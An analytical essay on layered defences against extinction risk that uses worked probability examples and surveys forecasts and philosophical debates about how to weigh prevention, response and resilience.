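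Suppose instead that the government improves a detector that the smugglers must pass near their target, whichever route they take. If the improvement halves their chances on both routes, to 5% and 4%, they still choose the road and the total risk halves. A proportional reduction therefore keeps its full value against these smugglers if it applies to every route they could take. But the government may not know every route. As Bunn notes, an attacker may think of a plan that the designers of the defences did not, which is why security organisations hire "red teams" to play the attackers and look for gaps.

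Strengthening a late layer can also reduce the total risk by more than the multiplication implies, because it may deter attempts. If the smugglers decide that a 5% chance of success is not worth the risk of prison, they may give up. An accident or a natural disease cannot be deterred, but it also will not look for another route. The fixed-factor assumption is therefore safer for accidents than for attacks, at least as far as the threat's own reactions are concerned.

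### Measures that affect several layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions between layers. Their example is traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which are meant to strengthen response. The restrictions might weaken resilience by slowing research on a treatment that would make the disease survivable. But they might also happen to hinder terrorists, or help people survive an enemy who is trying to reach everyone.

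To assess such a measure, one has to multiply all its effects together. If the restrictions halve g but the delay to the treatment raises e by half, the total risk falls to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it was. The restrictions are still worth having, but they cut the risk by 25%, not 50%. Terrorism is a different threat with its own chain, so one has to add the benefits against terrorists separately.

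Some conditions weaken many layers but cannot cause extinction themselves. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these *risk factors*. A regional war, for example, may damage the international cooperation that both prevention and response need, even if it never spreads. Poor global governance is another risk factor, as is countries' growing dependence on each other and on specialised suppliers, which can weaken resilience. Better global coordination may increase this dependence, so it could strengthen some layers while weakening resilience.

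A catastrophe can be a risk factor too, because a second one may arrive before defences have recovered. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. After a terrorist attack at another airport, so many flights were diverted to this one that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off, which had been a safeguard against collisions.

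Small effects at several layers compound into a large effect on the total risk. If a risk factor raises each of the three pass probabilities by a quarter, the total risk nearly doubles (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95). A project that cuts all three by a fifth leaves about 0.51 of the risk (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is almost as good as halving one of them.

Because of such effects, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues doubt that dividing resources between layers is necessarily the most important part of managing extinction risk. They leave open whether it is better to work on specific risks, groups of risks or the underlying risk factors. A fair comparison of these options has to count effects at every layer. An evaluator who looked only at prevention would conclude that the project that cuts all three pass probabilities by a fifth reduces the total risk by 20%, when the actual reduction is 49%.

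## Several threats, repeated attempts and uncertain probabilities

Halving a pass probability halves the risk from a single threat that makes one attempt. But planners usually face several threats, some of which make repeated attempts, and nobody knows the probabilities well.

### Adding up the routes

Nuclear war alone could cause extinction in more than one way, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two. In the first, a faulty early-warning system leads a nuclear power to believe it is under attack, so it launches its weapons, and a nuclear winter kills everyone. In the second, a conventional war escalates to nuclear weapons. Some people survive but never rebuild, and they later die in a catastrophe that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided.

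If each route has its own chain, the total risk is approximately the sum of the products:

p ≈ (c1 × g1 × e1) + (c2 × g2 × e2) + ...

The sum is slightly too high, because it counts cases where both routes would have led to extinction twice, but for small risks this hardly matters. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Route | c | g | e | Risk | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 40% |
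| Escalating war | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 60% |

A project's effect on the total is its proportional reduction on each route multiplied by that route's share, summed over the routes. A better early-warning system that halves c on the false-alarm route lowers the total by half of 40%, or 20%. A treaty on smaller arsenals that halves g on both routes lowers it by 50%. Food stores might halve e after a false alarm but cut it by only a quarter after an escalating war, which would lower the total by half of 40% plus a quarter of 60%, or 35%.

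Work on one route also has diminishing returns, unlike work on a single chain. Halving the false-alarm risk three times lowers the total by 20%, then 12.5%, then 7%, and further halvings cannot bring the total below 0.0006. Even if every halving cost the same, a planner should work on whichever route currently contributes more risk. Within that route, the planner would still put all the money into the cheapest layer, as in the constant-cost example.

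The starting probabilities therefore matter when a planner divides money between several routes, although they cancel when the money is divided between the layers of one route. At the best split, the last dollar spent on each route removes the same amount of risk, so responsiveness times the route's risk is equal across routes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not analyse this choice. They say that extending their formula to several risks would be straightforward, and that assuming particular curves for how the probabilities respond to spending could then give useful results.

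### Changing the mix of threats

A layer's overall figures can hide differences between routes. In the example, the two kinds of nuclear war have a combined probability of about 0.08. The better warning system lowers this to 0.07, a reduction of only 12.5%, but it lowers the risk of extinction by 20% because it prevents the kind of war that is more likely to end in extinction.

The opposite error is probably more common, because the threats that are easiest to stop are often the least dangerous. Suppose half of all threats are weak and get past each of two layers with probability 0.1, while the other half are strong and get past each with probability 0.5. For any particular threat, the layers fail independently. An analyst who tests each layer against the full mix finds that it lets 30% through, and might conclude that the total risk is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The correct figure is

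(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.13

The first layer stops most of the weak threats, so 83% of those that reach the second layer are strong. The second layer therefore lets through 43% of the threats that reach it, and the probability that a threat passes both layers is 0.30 × 0.433 = 0.13. This is 0.04 more than 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and the difference is the variance of the pass probability across threats, as in Eckhardt and Lee's analysis of programming mistakes.

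Now compare three improvements to the first layer:

| Improvement | Threats that get past the first layer | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.130 |
| Stop every weak threat | 0.25 (17% lower) | 0.125 (4% lower) |
| Lower the pass probability of strong threats from 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.25 (17% lower) | 0.105 (19% lower) |
| Halve the pass probability of both kinds | 0.15 (50% lower) | 0.065 (50% lower) |

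The first two improvements stop the same number of threats at the first layer, but one reduces the total risk about five times as much. When the first layer stops every weak threat, the second layer's pass probability rises from 0.43 to 0.50, so the fixed-factor assumption fails even though nobody at the second layer has become less careful. A safety agency that counts the accidents it prevents could easily miss the difference in risk, since its count would be the same in both cases.

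*Defense in Depth* models layers that tend to fail together by multiplying each additional layer's failure probability by a constant factor f. In the example, f would be 0.433 / 0.30, or 1.44. But the threats that remain get harder to stop with every layer, so a constant factor underestimates the total risk for long chains. With ten such layers, it gives 0.00016 instead of the correct 0.00049.

### Large separate dangers

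Adding the risks of different routes works only when they are small. Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers, one with a 10% chance of killing everyone and the other with a 90% chance. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the total risk is 91%. Removing the 10% danger lowers the total by one percentage point, to 90%, while removing the 90% danger lowers it by 81 points, to 10%.

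One might expect the larger danger to matter 9 times as much, because it is 9 times as likely. It matters 81 times as much because people who escape it are also 9 times as likely to survive what remains. (Halving the dangers gives the same ratio, with savings of 0.5 and 40.5 points.)

Removing the smaller danger is worth one point today, but it would be worth ten if someone had already removed the 90% danger. Safeguards against large separate dangers are therefore complements, whereas safeguards at different layers of a chain are substitutes.

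### Many attempts at the same layers

Some threats get many chances. Thousands of laboratories handle dangerous pathogens, for example, and computer networks face attacks all the time. *Defense in Depth* gives a formula for N independent attempts against n independent layers that each fail with probability p. One attempt gets past every layer with probability pⁿ, so it fails with probability 1 − pⁿ. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

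1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If three layers each fail a tenth of the time, an attempt succeeds once in a thousand. After 1,000 attempts, the probability of at least one success is 63%. Halving the pass probability of any one layer halves the risk from a single attempt, but it lowers the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts by only 38%, to 39%. The choice of layer makes no difference because the result depends only on the product of the three pass probabilities.

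The expected *number* of successes does halve, from 1 to 0.5. A small expected number is almost the same as the probability of at least one success. But when the expected number is large, many of the successes that an improvement prevents would have come after the first, and preventing those does not help if the first is fatal.

| Attempts | Expected successes | Risk | Risk after halving one layer | Reduction |
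|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

With 10,000 attempts, halving the probability per attempt once barely reduces the overall risk, but halving it four times would bring the risk down to 46%. This is another way in which a near-certain failure can be hard to halve at first and much easier later.

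The formula gives a more encouraging result for adding layers. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that n layers can withstand about L / pⁿ attempts for a fixed small risk L. This number grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer fails a tenth of the time, one more layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. In Lohn's example, ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk from five attempts at one in a thousand. By the same formula, 17 more such defences would keep it there against five million attempts.

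Both results require independence. Independence between layers helps the defender, but independence between attempts helps the attacker, because a thousand copies of the same attack are little better than one. Lohn observes that copies of a computer worm today typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. In the three-layer example, a thousand identical attempts would have a 0.1% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% for a thousand independent attempts. Lohn worries that AI agents might be creative enough to make each attack different.

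### Attackers who learn

Lohn also considers attackers who remember what worked, and so need to get past each layer only once. Against three layers that each fail a tenth of the time, they need 30 attempts on average, compared with 1,000 for attackers who start afresh every time, because the expected numbers of attempts for each layer are added instead of multiplied.

The defences can still work if failed attempts give the attacker away, so that the defender can repair everything. Let d be the probability of detection after each failed attempt. The attacker gets past a layer before detection with probability

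p / (p + d − p × d)

With the running example's pass probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.01 for three layers, and d = 0.05, a persistent attacker gets past the layers undetected with probabilities of 0.83, 0.95 and 0.17. The total risk is therefore 13%, up from 0.1% for a single attempt. Halving a layer's single-attempt probability now cuts the total by 17% at the first layer, 9% at the second and 46% at the third. The two weaker layers rarely stop a persistent attacker, so the strongest one provides most of the protection.

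Lohn's own figures for this model show a much lower risk because they use the average number of failed attempts. In one example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes 20 attempts on average to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection. Lohn puts the chance that at least one attacker gets through at less than 5%. But the number of attempts varies, and the attackers who need few attempts are the ones who escape detection. With the formula above, each attacker has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of success, and the chance that at least one of the 100,000 succeeds is about 99%.

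### When the pass probabilities are uncertain

Averaging too early causes a similar error when a planner does not know the pass probabilities. Suppose two layers either both fail 1% of the time or both fail 10% of the time, and the planner considers the two cases equally likely. Each layer's average pass probability is 0.055, and multiplying the averages gives 0.003025. The average of the product is

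(0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.00505

which is two thirds higher. Apostolakis and Kaplan warned risk analysts about this mistake in 1981.

The calculation resembles the one for weak and strong threats, except that only one of the two cases is true here, whereas both kinds of threat existed there. The chain rule still gives the right answer if the planner updates the probability of each case after a failure. If the first layer fails, the probability of the bad case rises from 50% to 91%, so the planner should expect the second layer to fail with probability 0.092. The probability that both fail is then 0.055 × 0.092, or about 0.00505. Multiplying the averages is correct if learning about one layer would not change the planner's estimate for the other.

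A project may also work in only one of the cases. Halving one layer's pass probability lowers the average risk by 49.5% if it happens only in the bad case, and by 0.5% if it happens only in the good case. The effects differ because the bad case accounts for 99% of the average risk, like a route with a 99% share. This is one reason some people plan around the worst cases.

Models of real plants have far more than two uncertain inputs. *Which Parameters Are Important?* (Antoniano‐Villalobos, Borgonovo and Siriwardena, 2018) adapts the differential importance measure to average risk, which also lets analysts check how the scores change when they stop assuming that the inputs are independent. The paper applies the measure to a loss-of-coolant accident at a test reactor.

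The severity of nuclear winter is one unknown that plausibly affects two layers. If smoke would block sunlight for years, a nuclear war is more likely to become a global catastrophe, and that catastrophe is more likely to cause extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes how participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament disagreed about the severity. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one. Averaging these views separately for g and for e, and then multiplying the averages, will underestimate the risk.

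Earlier stages of a nuclear war are uncertain too. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found an "extraordinary level of uncertainty" in estimates of escalation. One source of disagreement was how much the nature of the first crisis affects what happens next. If the effect is large, g differs between routes, and a single figure for escalation would hide the difference.

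Uncertainty that all *attempts* share has the opposite effect and lowers the total risk. A thousand attempts that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success give a total risk of 63%. Suppose the planner instead thinks each attempt's chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 19 in 10,000. The average chance is still 1 in 1,000, but the total risk is 10% in one case and 85% in the other, for an average of 47%.

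### What forecasters imply about resilience

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is one of the few sources that allow a rough estimate of e for several threats. In it, 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the probability by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They also estimated the probability by 2100 of extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000. Dividing the second probability by the first gives an implied probability of extinction given a catastrophe, as with the 2008 Oxford survey.

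Hadshar reports the forecasts for AI, and Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports those for pathogens. The table gives group medians. The experts in each row specialize in that row's danger, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Extinction | Implied ratio | Experts: catastrophe | Extinction | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
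| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 11% | 20% | 6% | 30% |

Separating the stages helps show where the groups disagree. For nuclear weapons, the experts' extinction forecast is 7.4 times the superforecasters'. Their catastrophe forecast is only twice as high, while their implied ratio of extinction to catastrophe is 3.7 times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict. The pattern is stronger for engineered pathogens, where the extinction forecasts differ by a factor of 100. That is a factor of about 4 from the catastrophe forecasts multiplied by about 27 from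 the implied ratio.

For AI, by contrast, the extinction forecasts differ by a factor of 8, and nearly all of that difference comes from the catastrophe forecasts, since the implied ratios are similar, at 18% and 25%. Better evidence about prevention and response would therefore do more to settle the disagreement about AI, while for engineered pandemics the groups mainly need evidence about whether anyone would survive.

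The ratio for "any cause" is harder to use. It is an average over very different causes, so it would rise if nuclear war became less likely, even if the chance of surviving each kind of catastrophe stayed the same.

The forecasts also give a rough idea of each route's share of the total risk. AI accounts for about a quarter of the superforecasters' total for catastrophe but 38% of their total for extinction, so halving the chance that any one layer against AI fails would lower their total extinction risk by 19%. However, their forecasts for the separate causes, including 0.0043% for natural dangers other than disease, add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. They may have had other dangers in mind, or the gap may arise because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. If 0.47% were the right total, the same change would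 lower it by 40%.

### How far to trust these ratios

As in the Oxford survey, the ratios may not match any forecaster's own view. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 20%, and of extinction at 0.5%, 0.1% and 10%. The medians are 10% and 0.5%, so their ratio is 5%, but the forecasters' own ratios are 50%, 1% and 50%. It would be better to calculate each person's ratio first and then take the median.

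Individual forecasts in the tournament varied enough for this to matter. According to a reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100, excluding seven people, ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

Some groups were also very small. Only 7 biorisk experts answered the final survey on pathogens, and Williams warns against treating them as representative, partly because the organisers recruited some people for their interest in existential risk. The 33% ratio for engineered pathogens, the most striking number in the table, is therefore one of the least reliable.

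Very small probabilities are hard to elicit. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said that researchers do not know how to do it, so the numbers could be too high or too low. A comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points to a parallel survey of the public, in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants. If asking for percentages inflates tiny estimates, it would raise the extinction forecasts more than the catastrophe forecasts and make the ratios too high.

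The definitions probably bias the ratios downwards as estimates of e. A disaster that kills 10% of humanity may be much smaller than a global catastrophe in the three-layer model, which might threaten the future of civilisation, so the ratios include some of the protection provided by response. A catastrophe in 2095 could also lead to extinction in 2120, which a forecast ending in 2100 would not count.

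The evidence so far does not favour either superforecasters or experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers. The two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relation to beliefs about long-term risk. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. This casts some doubt on both groups' 2022 forecasts for AI, although it bears more on how soon powerful systems would arrive than on who would survive a catastrophe.

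*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Karger suggested in the interview that this might reflect different beliefs about how fragile or resilient the world is. If so, uncertainty about that one question affects many layers and threats together, and multiplying average pass probabilities would underestimate the risk from each threat.

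A newer survey calculates ratios for each respondent, though for a different quantity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from May and June 2026 of catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The published highlights include no forecasts of extinction, so they give no new estimate of e, but they do give AI's share of the total risk of catastrophe. The median expert's figure was about 30% in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one. At those shares, halving the risk of an AI catastrophe would lower the total risk by about 15% in the slow scenario and by about a third in the rapid one.

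## Harm that stops short of extinction

Halving the pass probability of any layer halves the risk of extinction, but people care about more than extinction. A disaster that killed everyone living in cities would kill more than half of humanity, yet it would not count towards p. In the podcast by Koehler and colleagues, Cotton-Barratt said that people should obviously worry about such disasters, and called caring only about extinction "a slightly weird position". Including them means replacing the probability of extinction with an expected loss that counts the harm at every stage.

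### Why earlier layers gain

Let D1 be the harm that a catastrophe does, D2 the added harm if it becomes global, and D3 the added harm if it ends in extinction. The expected loss is

L = c × [D1 + g × (D2 + e × D3)]

Multiplying this out gives one term for each stage:

L = (c × D1) + (c × g × D2) + (c × g × e × D3)

Now cut one pass probability by the fraction r and leave the others unchanged. The loss falls by r times every term that contains that probability:

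- Cutting c saves r × (c × D1 + c × g × D2 + c × g × e × D3).
- Cutting g saves r × (c × g × D2 + c × g × e × D3).
- Cutting e saves r × (c × g × e × D3).

Each saving equals the next one down plus a term that cannot be negative, as long as D1 and D2 are not negative. For equal proportional reductions, an earlier layer is therefore worth at least as much as a later one. The layers are worth exactly the same only if D1 and D2 are both zero, so that nothing but extinction matters. (The same proof works for a chain of any length.)

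In the running example, c = 0.20, g = 0.50 and e = 0.01. Suppose that D1 is 1 and D2 is 100, in whatever unit measures harm. The table shows the expected loss for two values of D3:

| Change | Loss if D3 = 10,000 | Loss if D3 = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 10,010.2 |
| Halve c | 10.1 | 5,005.1 |
| Halve g | 10.2 | 5,005.2 |
| Halve e | 15.2 | 5,010.2 |

With the smaller D3, halving e reduces the expected loss only about half as much as halving c, because half of that loss comes from catastrophes that humanity survives. With the larger D3, extinction accounts for 99.9% of the expected loss, and the three cuts reduce it almost equally.

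The proof applies to cuts of equal proportion, which may differ in cost. If halving c costs $80 million and halving e costs $20 million, as in the earlier example of laboratories and shelters, the shelters are still the better buy with the smaller D3, at about $4 million per unit of loss prevented, compared with $8 million for the laboratories.

The size of e also matters now, although it made no difference when extinction was the only outcome. If e were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, with D3 at 10,000, extinction would contribute only about 1% of the expected loss, so halving e would reduce the total by about 0.5%.

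Some projects also reduce the harm itself. David Denkenberger works on ways to feed people when crops fail, for example after a nuclear war has blocked out the sun. This work would count as resilience, but it could also save billions of people in a disaster that would not have killed everyone, so it lowers D2 as well as e. The proof covers only the effect on e, so relying on it would undervalue this work.

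### How much worse extinction would have to be

Resilience falls far behind response when e × D3 is much smaller than D2. The two quantities are equal when D3 is D2 divided by e, so in the running example extinction would have to add 100 times as much harm as a global catastrophe.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, quote two estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that allow the same calculation for nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, and the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at about 0.1%. The permanent loss of that potential would have to add 50 times as much harm as the war itself to make up half of the expected loss.

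They also give an example with two layers, in which there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. Paying researchers to do safer work would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a network that monitors water supplies for new pathogens would halve the chance that an outbreak leads to existential catastrophe. Either would halve the existential risk, but safer research would also make an outbreak half as likely, which may matter a great deal to anyone who might catch the disease.

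### Views on how bad extinction is

If only people alive today matter, extinction is not much worse than a catastrophe that kills most of them. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, in a world of fewer than 9 billion people. Extinction would then add at most about 4 billion deaths. If e is 0.01, halving e would save less than 1% as many lives as halving g.

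This view can still justify spending a lot to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley calculate that cutting the risk of a global catastrophe over a decade by half a percentage point would be worth about $8 trillion to Americans alone, over 20 times the $400 billion cost. But the view gives little reason to build refuges in which a small group could survive and later rebuild, because they would save few of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley call refuges "pure longtermist goods" and suggest that governments spend as much on them as citizens are willing to pay on moral grounds. An average of $5 per American per year would raise $1.65 billion annually.

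Many philosophers think extinction would be far worse than the deaths alone would make it. Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and held that the difference between them is much greater than the remaining 1% of deaths would suggest. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad lists reasons philosophers have given for this view. An enormous number of future people would never live. Art, science and philosophy would end, as would every culture and family, and people's projects would stay unfinished. Some of these reasons make D3 grow with the number of future lives, but others, such as the unfinished projects, do not obviously do so.

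Counting future lives can make D3 enormous. *Paper summary*, an outline of Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's case for "strong longtermism", includes a calculation with an expected future population of 10^24. If a global catastrophe kills 5 billion people and the only other loss is that future population, extinction contributes half of the expected loss when e is 5 in a million billion. At the larger values of e that people seriously discuss, halving e reduces the expected loss by almost as much as halving g.

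Others reject the whole comparison. *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* cites the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that non-existence is better than existence. On this view D3 could be negative, and halving e would then increase the expected loss. The order of the layers would stay the same, because the proof doesn't depend on any assumption about D3.

Whether ordinary people judge extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction depends on what they have just thought about. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged it uniquely bad. This rose to 50% when they were prompted to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

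### Why a large future may not settle it

Even someone who values future people as much as present ones has to estimate how long humanity would otherwise last. Thorstad starts with a simple model, due to Ord, in which every century is worth v and carries the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

The future is worth 4 centuries if r, the extinction risk per century, is 20%, and 999 centuries if r is 0.1%. Suppose a global catastrophe does as much harm as losing half a century, and extinction costs all the centuries after this one. If e is 0.01, halving e reduces expected harm only 7% as much as halving g when r is 20%, but 95% as much when r is 0.1%. People who think the risk of extinction is high in every century therefore have less reason to treat the layers as equal.

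The future is worth more if centuries improve. With r at 20%, its value rises from 4 times that of the present century to 20 times if each century is worth v more than the one before. The future is also worth more if the danger is temporary. If the risk were 20% in this century and the next but 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century would secure a future worth 800 times as much as the present one. Thorstad calls the idea that the danger is temporary the "time of perils" hypothesis and argues that the evidence for it is weak.

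A catastrophe that humanity survives could also affect the distant future, which would raise D2. In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) compares humanity to a sapling whose owner wants it to become a great redwood but does not understand how saplings work. The owner would try to protect it from all serious damage, not just death. If D3 is 10,000,000, as in the second column of the table, a global catastrophe that made the long-term future 1% worse would do about 100,000 units of lasting harm, about the same as a 1% chance of extinction. Halving e would then reduce expected harm only half as much as halving g, even for someone who cares almost exclusively about the distant future.

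A very large D3 makes the layers nearly equal only if humanity recovers almost completely from a global catastrophe it survives. Nobody knows whether a severe catastrophe would leave lasting damage of 1% or 0.01%, or possibly make people wiser.

### Is extinction probability the right measure?

Vasco Grilo and Owen Cotton-Barratt discussed this question on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024. In *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, Grilo (2024) accepted that equal proportional reductions have the same effect on the probability of extinction, but doubted that this probability was the right thing to measure. Grilo preferred to measure the expected value of the lives a project saves, including effects on the distant future.

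In Grilo's model, a life saved is worth more when fewer people are left. If the population falls to a thousandth of its size within a year, each life saved is worth 1,000 times as much as in normal times. But larger falls are less likely: Grilo assumed that the probability of the population falling by more than a factor x is proportional to x^(−α), and used the XPT superforecasters' forecasts to estimate α at 0.153. Multiplying the value of a life by the probability density gives a thousandfold fall only 35% of the weight of a normal year. Grilo therefore expected prevention to deserve more money than response, and response more than resilience.

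Cotton-Barratt replied that the 2020 paper was explicitly about extinction. He agreed that society should put more into response "and especially prevention" than the paper's recommended balance, because these also serve other things people value. The two therefore agree that the layers are equivalent for extinction alone, and that earlier layers deserve more once other harms count. The staged-loss formula implies both points.

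Cotton-Barratt objected that the curve in Grilo's model makes extinction almost impossible by assumption, and that the very largest disasters may come from a different mechanism, such as a new technology. Grilo answered that extinction within a single year is extremely unlikely, and put the annual chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. Cotton-Barratt did not find such numbers crazy for the world as it is now, but thought nearly all the risk came from powerful new technology.

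Another commenter, Stan Pinsent, pointed out that a probability density compares disasters of exact sizes and ignores how wide a range of sizes each project covers. Grilo's method gives wars with exactly 100 deaths 63,000 times as much weight as wars with exactly 100,000. But when Grilo compared wars with 10 to 100 deaths and wars with 100,000 to a million, the smaller wars got only 251 times as much weight, although these ranges are further apart. Grilo conceded that ranges might be the better way to think about preventing war deaths.

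The same correction reverses Grilo's main result. With α at 0.153, a fall in population by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 is about a third as likely as a fall by a factor of 10 to 100, but each life saved in it is worth 1,000 times as much. A project that would save one life in the larger fall is therefore worth about 350 times as much as one that would save a life in the smaller fall. The first project is worth more whenever α is below 1, and Grilo's highest estimate was 0.313. The argument for favouring earlier layers is sound, but it has to rest on D1 and D2, not on this model.

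### Recovery after a collapse

If a global catastrophe destroys civilisation without killing everyone, the survivors may still die out later, as in the earlier example of an escalating war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that this could happen even if they rebuild, because the new civilisation might be more fragile, and that it could take hundreds or thousands of years. Recovery is then a further factor in the chain. Let d be the probability that a global catastrophe kills everyone directly, k the probability that it instead makes civilisation collapse, and u the probability that a collapsed civilisation eventually dies out. Then

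e = d + k × u

In February 2020, Koehler asked Cotton-Barratt to estimate u, leaving aside threats that actively try to kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt thought several years of research with a good team could plausibly lead him to an estimate above 10% or to one below 0.1%. If d is 0.002 and k is 0.5, a u of 10% makes e 0.052, and halving u would cut e by 48%. With u at 0.1%, e is 0.0025, and halving u would cut it by only 10%. Research on recovery could therefore change which part of the resilience layer is worth strengthening.

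Some of Cotton-Barratt's uncertainty was about technology. Survivors might lack easily available fossil fuels for a second industrial revolution, but they could salvage refined metal from the ruins, and Koehler added that they would still have books. Cotton-Barratt was moderately optimistic that rebuilding would be technically possible if the environment was not too damaged. He was less sure about politics, which he guessed mattered most. A nuclear war might leave survivors hostile and distrustful, or it might convince them to cooperate to prevent another.

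Luisa Rodriguez studied recovery in more detail and was fairly optimistic about survival. In an earlier interview included in 80,000 Hours' compilation *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Rodriguez describes disasters that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people. Even the last would leave about 800,000 survivors. Rodriguez found it "pretty implausible" that a nuclear winter would cause extinction, because it was hard to see how that would happen.

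If people survived for a very long time but never rebuilt, the outcome would not count as extinction, but most of the value that longtermists hope for would be lost. The expected loss therefore needs another term for permanent collapse. Halving c or g would also halve this term. A shelter that only kept its occupants alive would not reduce it, but one that also preserved tools, seeds and technical knowledge might.

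## Whether such models justify ranking layers

If extinction is the only outcome that matters, halving any layer's pass probability is equally valuable, so the model alone gives no reason to favor one layer. People still use it to argue for one layer over the others, on the grounds that the layer is the weakest, that cutting its pass probability by one percentage point lowers total risk the most, or that it has received the least money. Each of these arguments needs a further premise about cost.

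### The weakest layer

In the running example, the pass probabilities are 0.20 for prevention, 0.50 for response and 0.01 for resilience. The argument for working on the weakest layer goes like this:

1. A threat must get through all three layers to cause extinction.
2. Response lets through the largest share of the threats that reach it.
3. So response is the best layer to strengthen.

Both premises are true in the example, but the conclusion follows only if the response layer's pass probability is also the easiest to halve. A high pass probability is poor evidence of that, because the layer may have been neglected, or it may have several separate faults, any one of which would defeat it.

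The argument probably appeals to people partly because of the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. A chain breaks when any link breaks, but a threat must get through every layer of protection, so the total risk can never exceed the pass probability of the *strongest* layer. As long as e stays at 0.01, the total cannot rise above 1%, however badly prevention and response perform.

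### The layer where a percentage point counts most

This argument leads to the opposite choice. Removing a percentage point at resilience lowers the total risk 20 times as much as removing one at prevention, so resilience looks like the best layer to work on. The missing premise is that removing a point takes about the same resources at every layer.

The argument is easy to repair once the prices are known. In the earlier example, halving c costs $80 million and removes 10 points, while halving e costs $20 million and removes half a point. A point therefore costs $8 million at prevention and $40 million at resilience. A point at resilience costs five times as much but reduces the total risk 20 times as much, so the shelters are four times better value than safer laboratories. Comparing the cost per halving, $80 million against $20 million, gives the same answer in one step.

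### The layer that has received the least money

Funders often treat a layer's neglect as a sign that their money will achieve a lot there. This inference holds only if each further halving of the risk at a layer costs more than the last, the neglected layer has received less money from all sources combined, and the layers would be about equally easy to improve if they had received the same amount.

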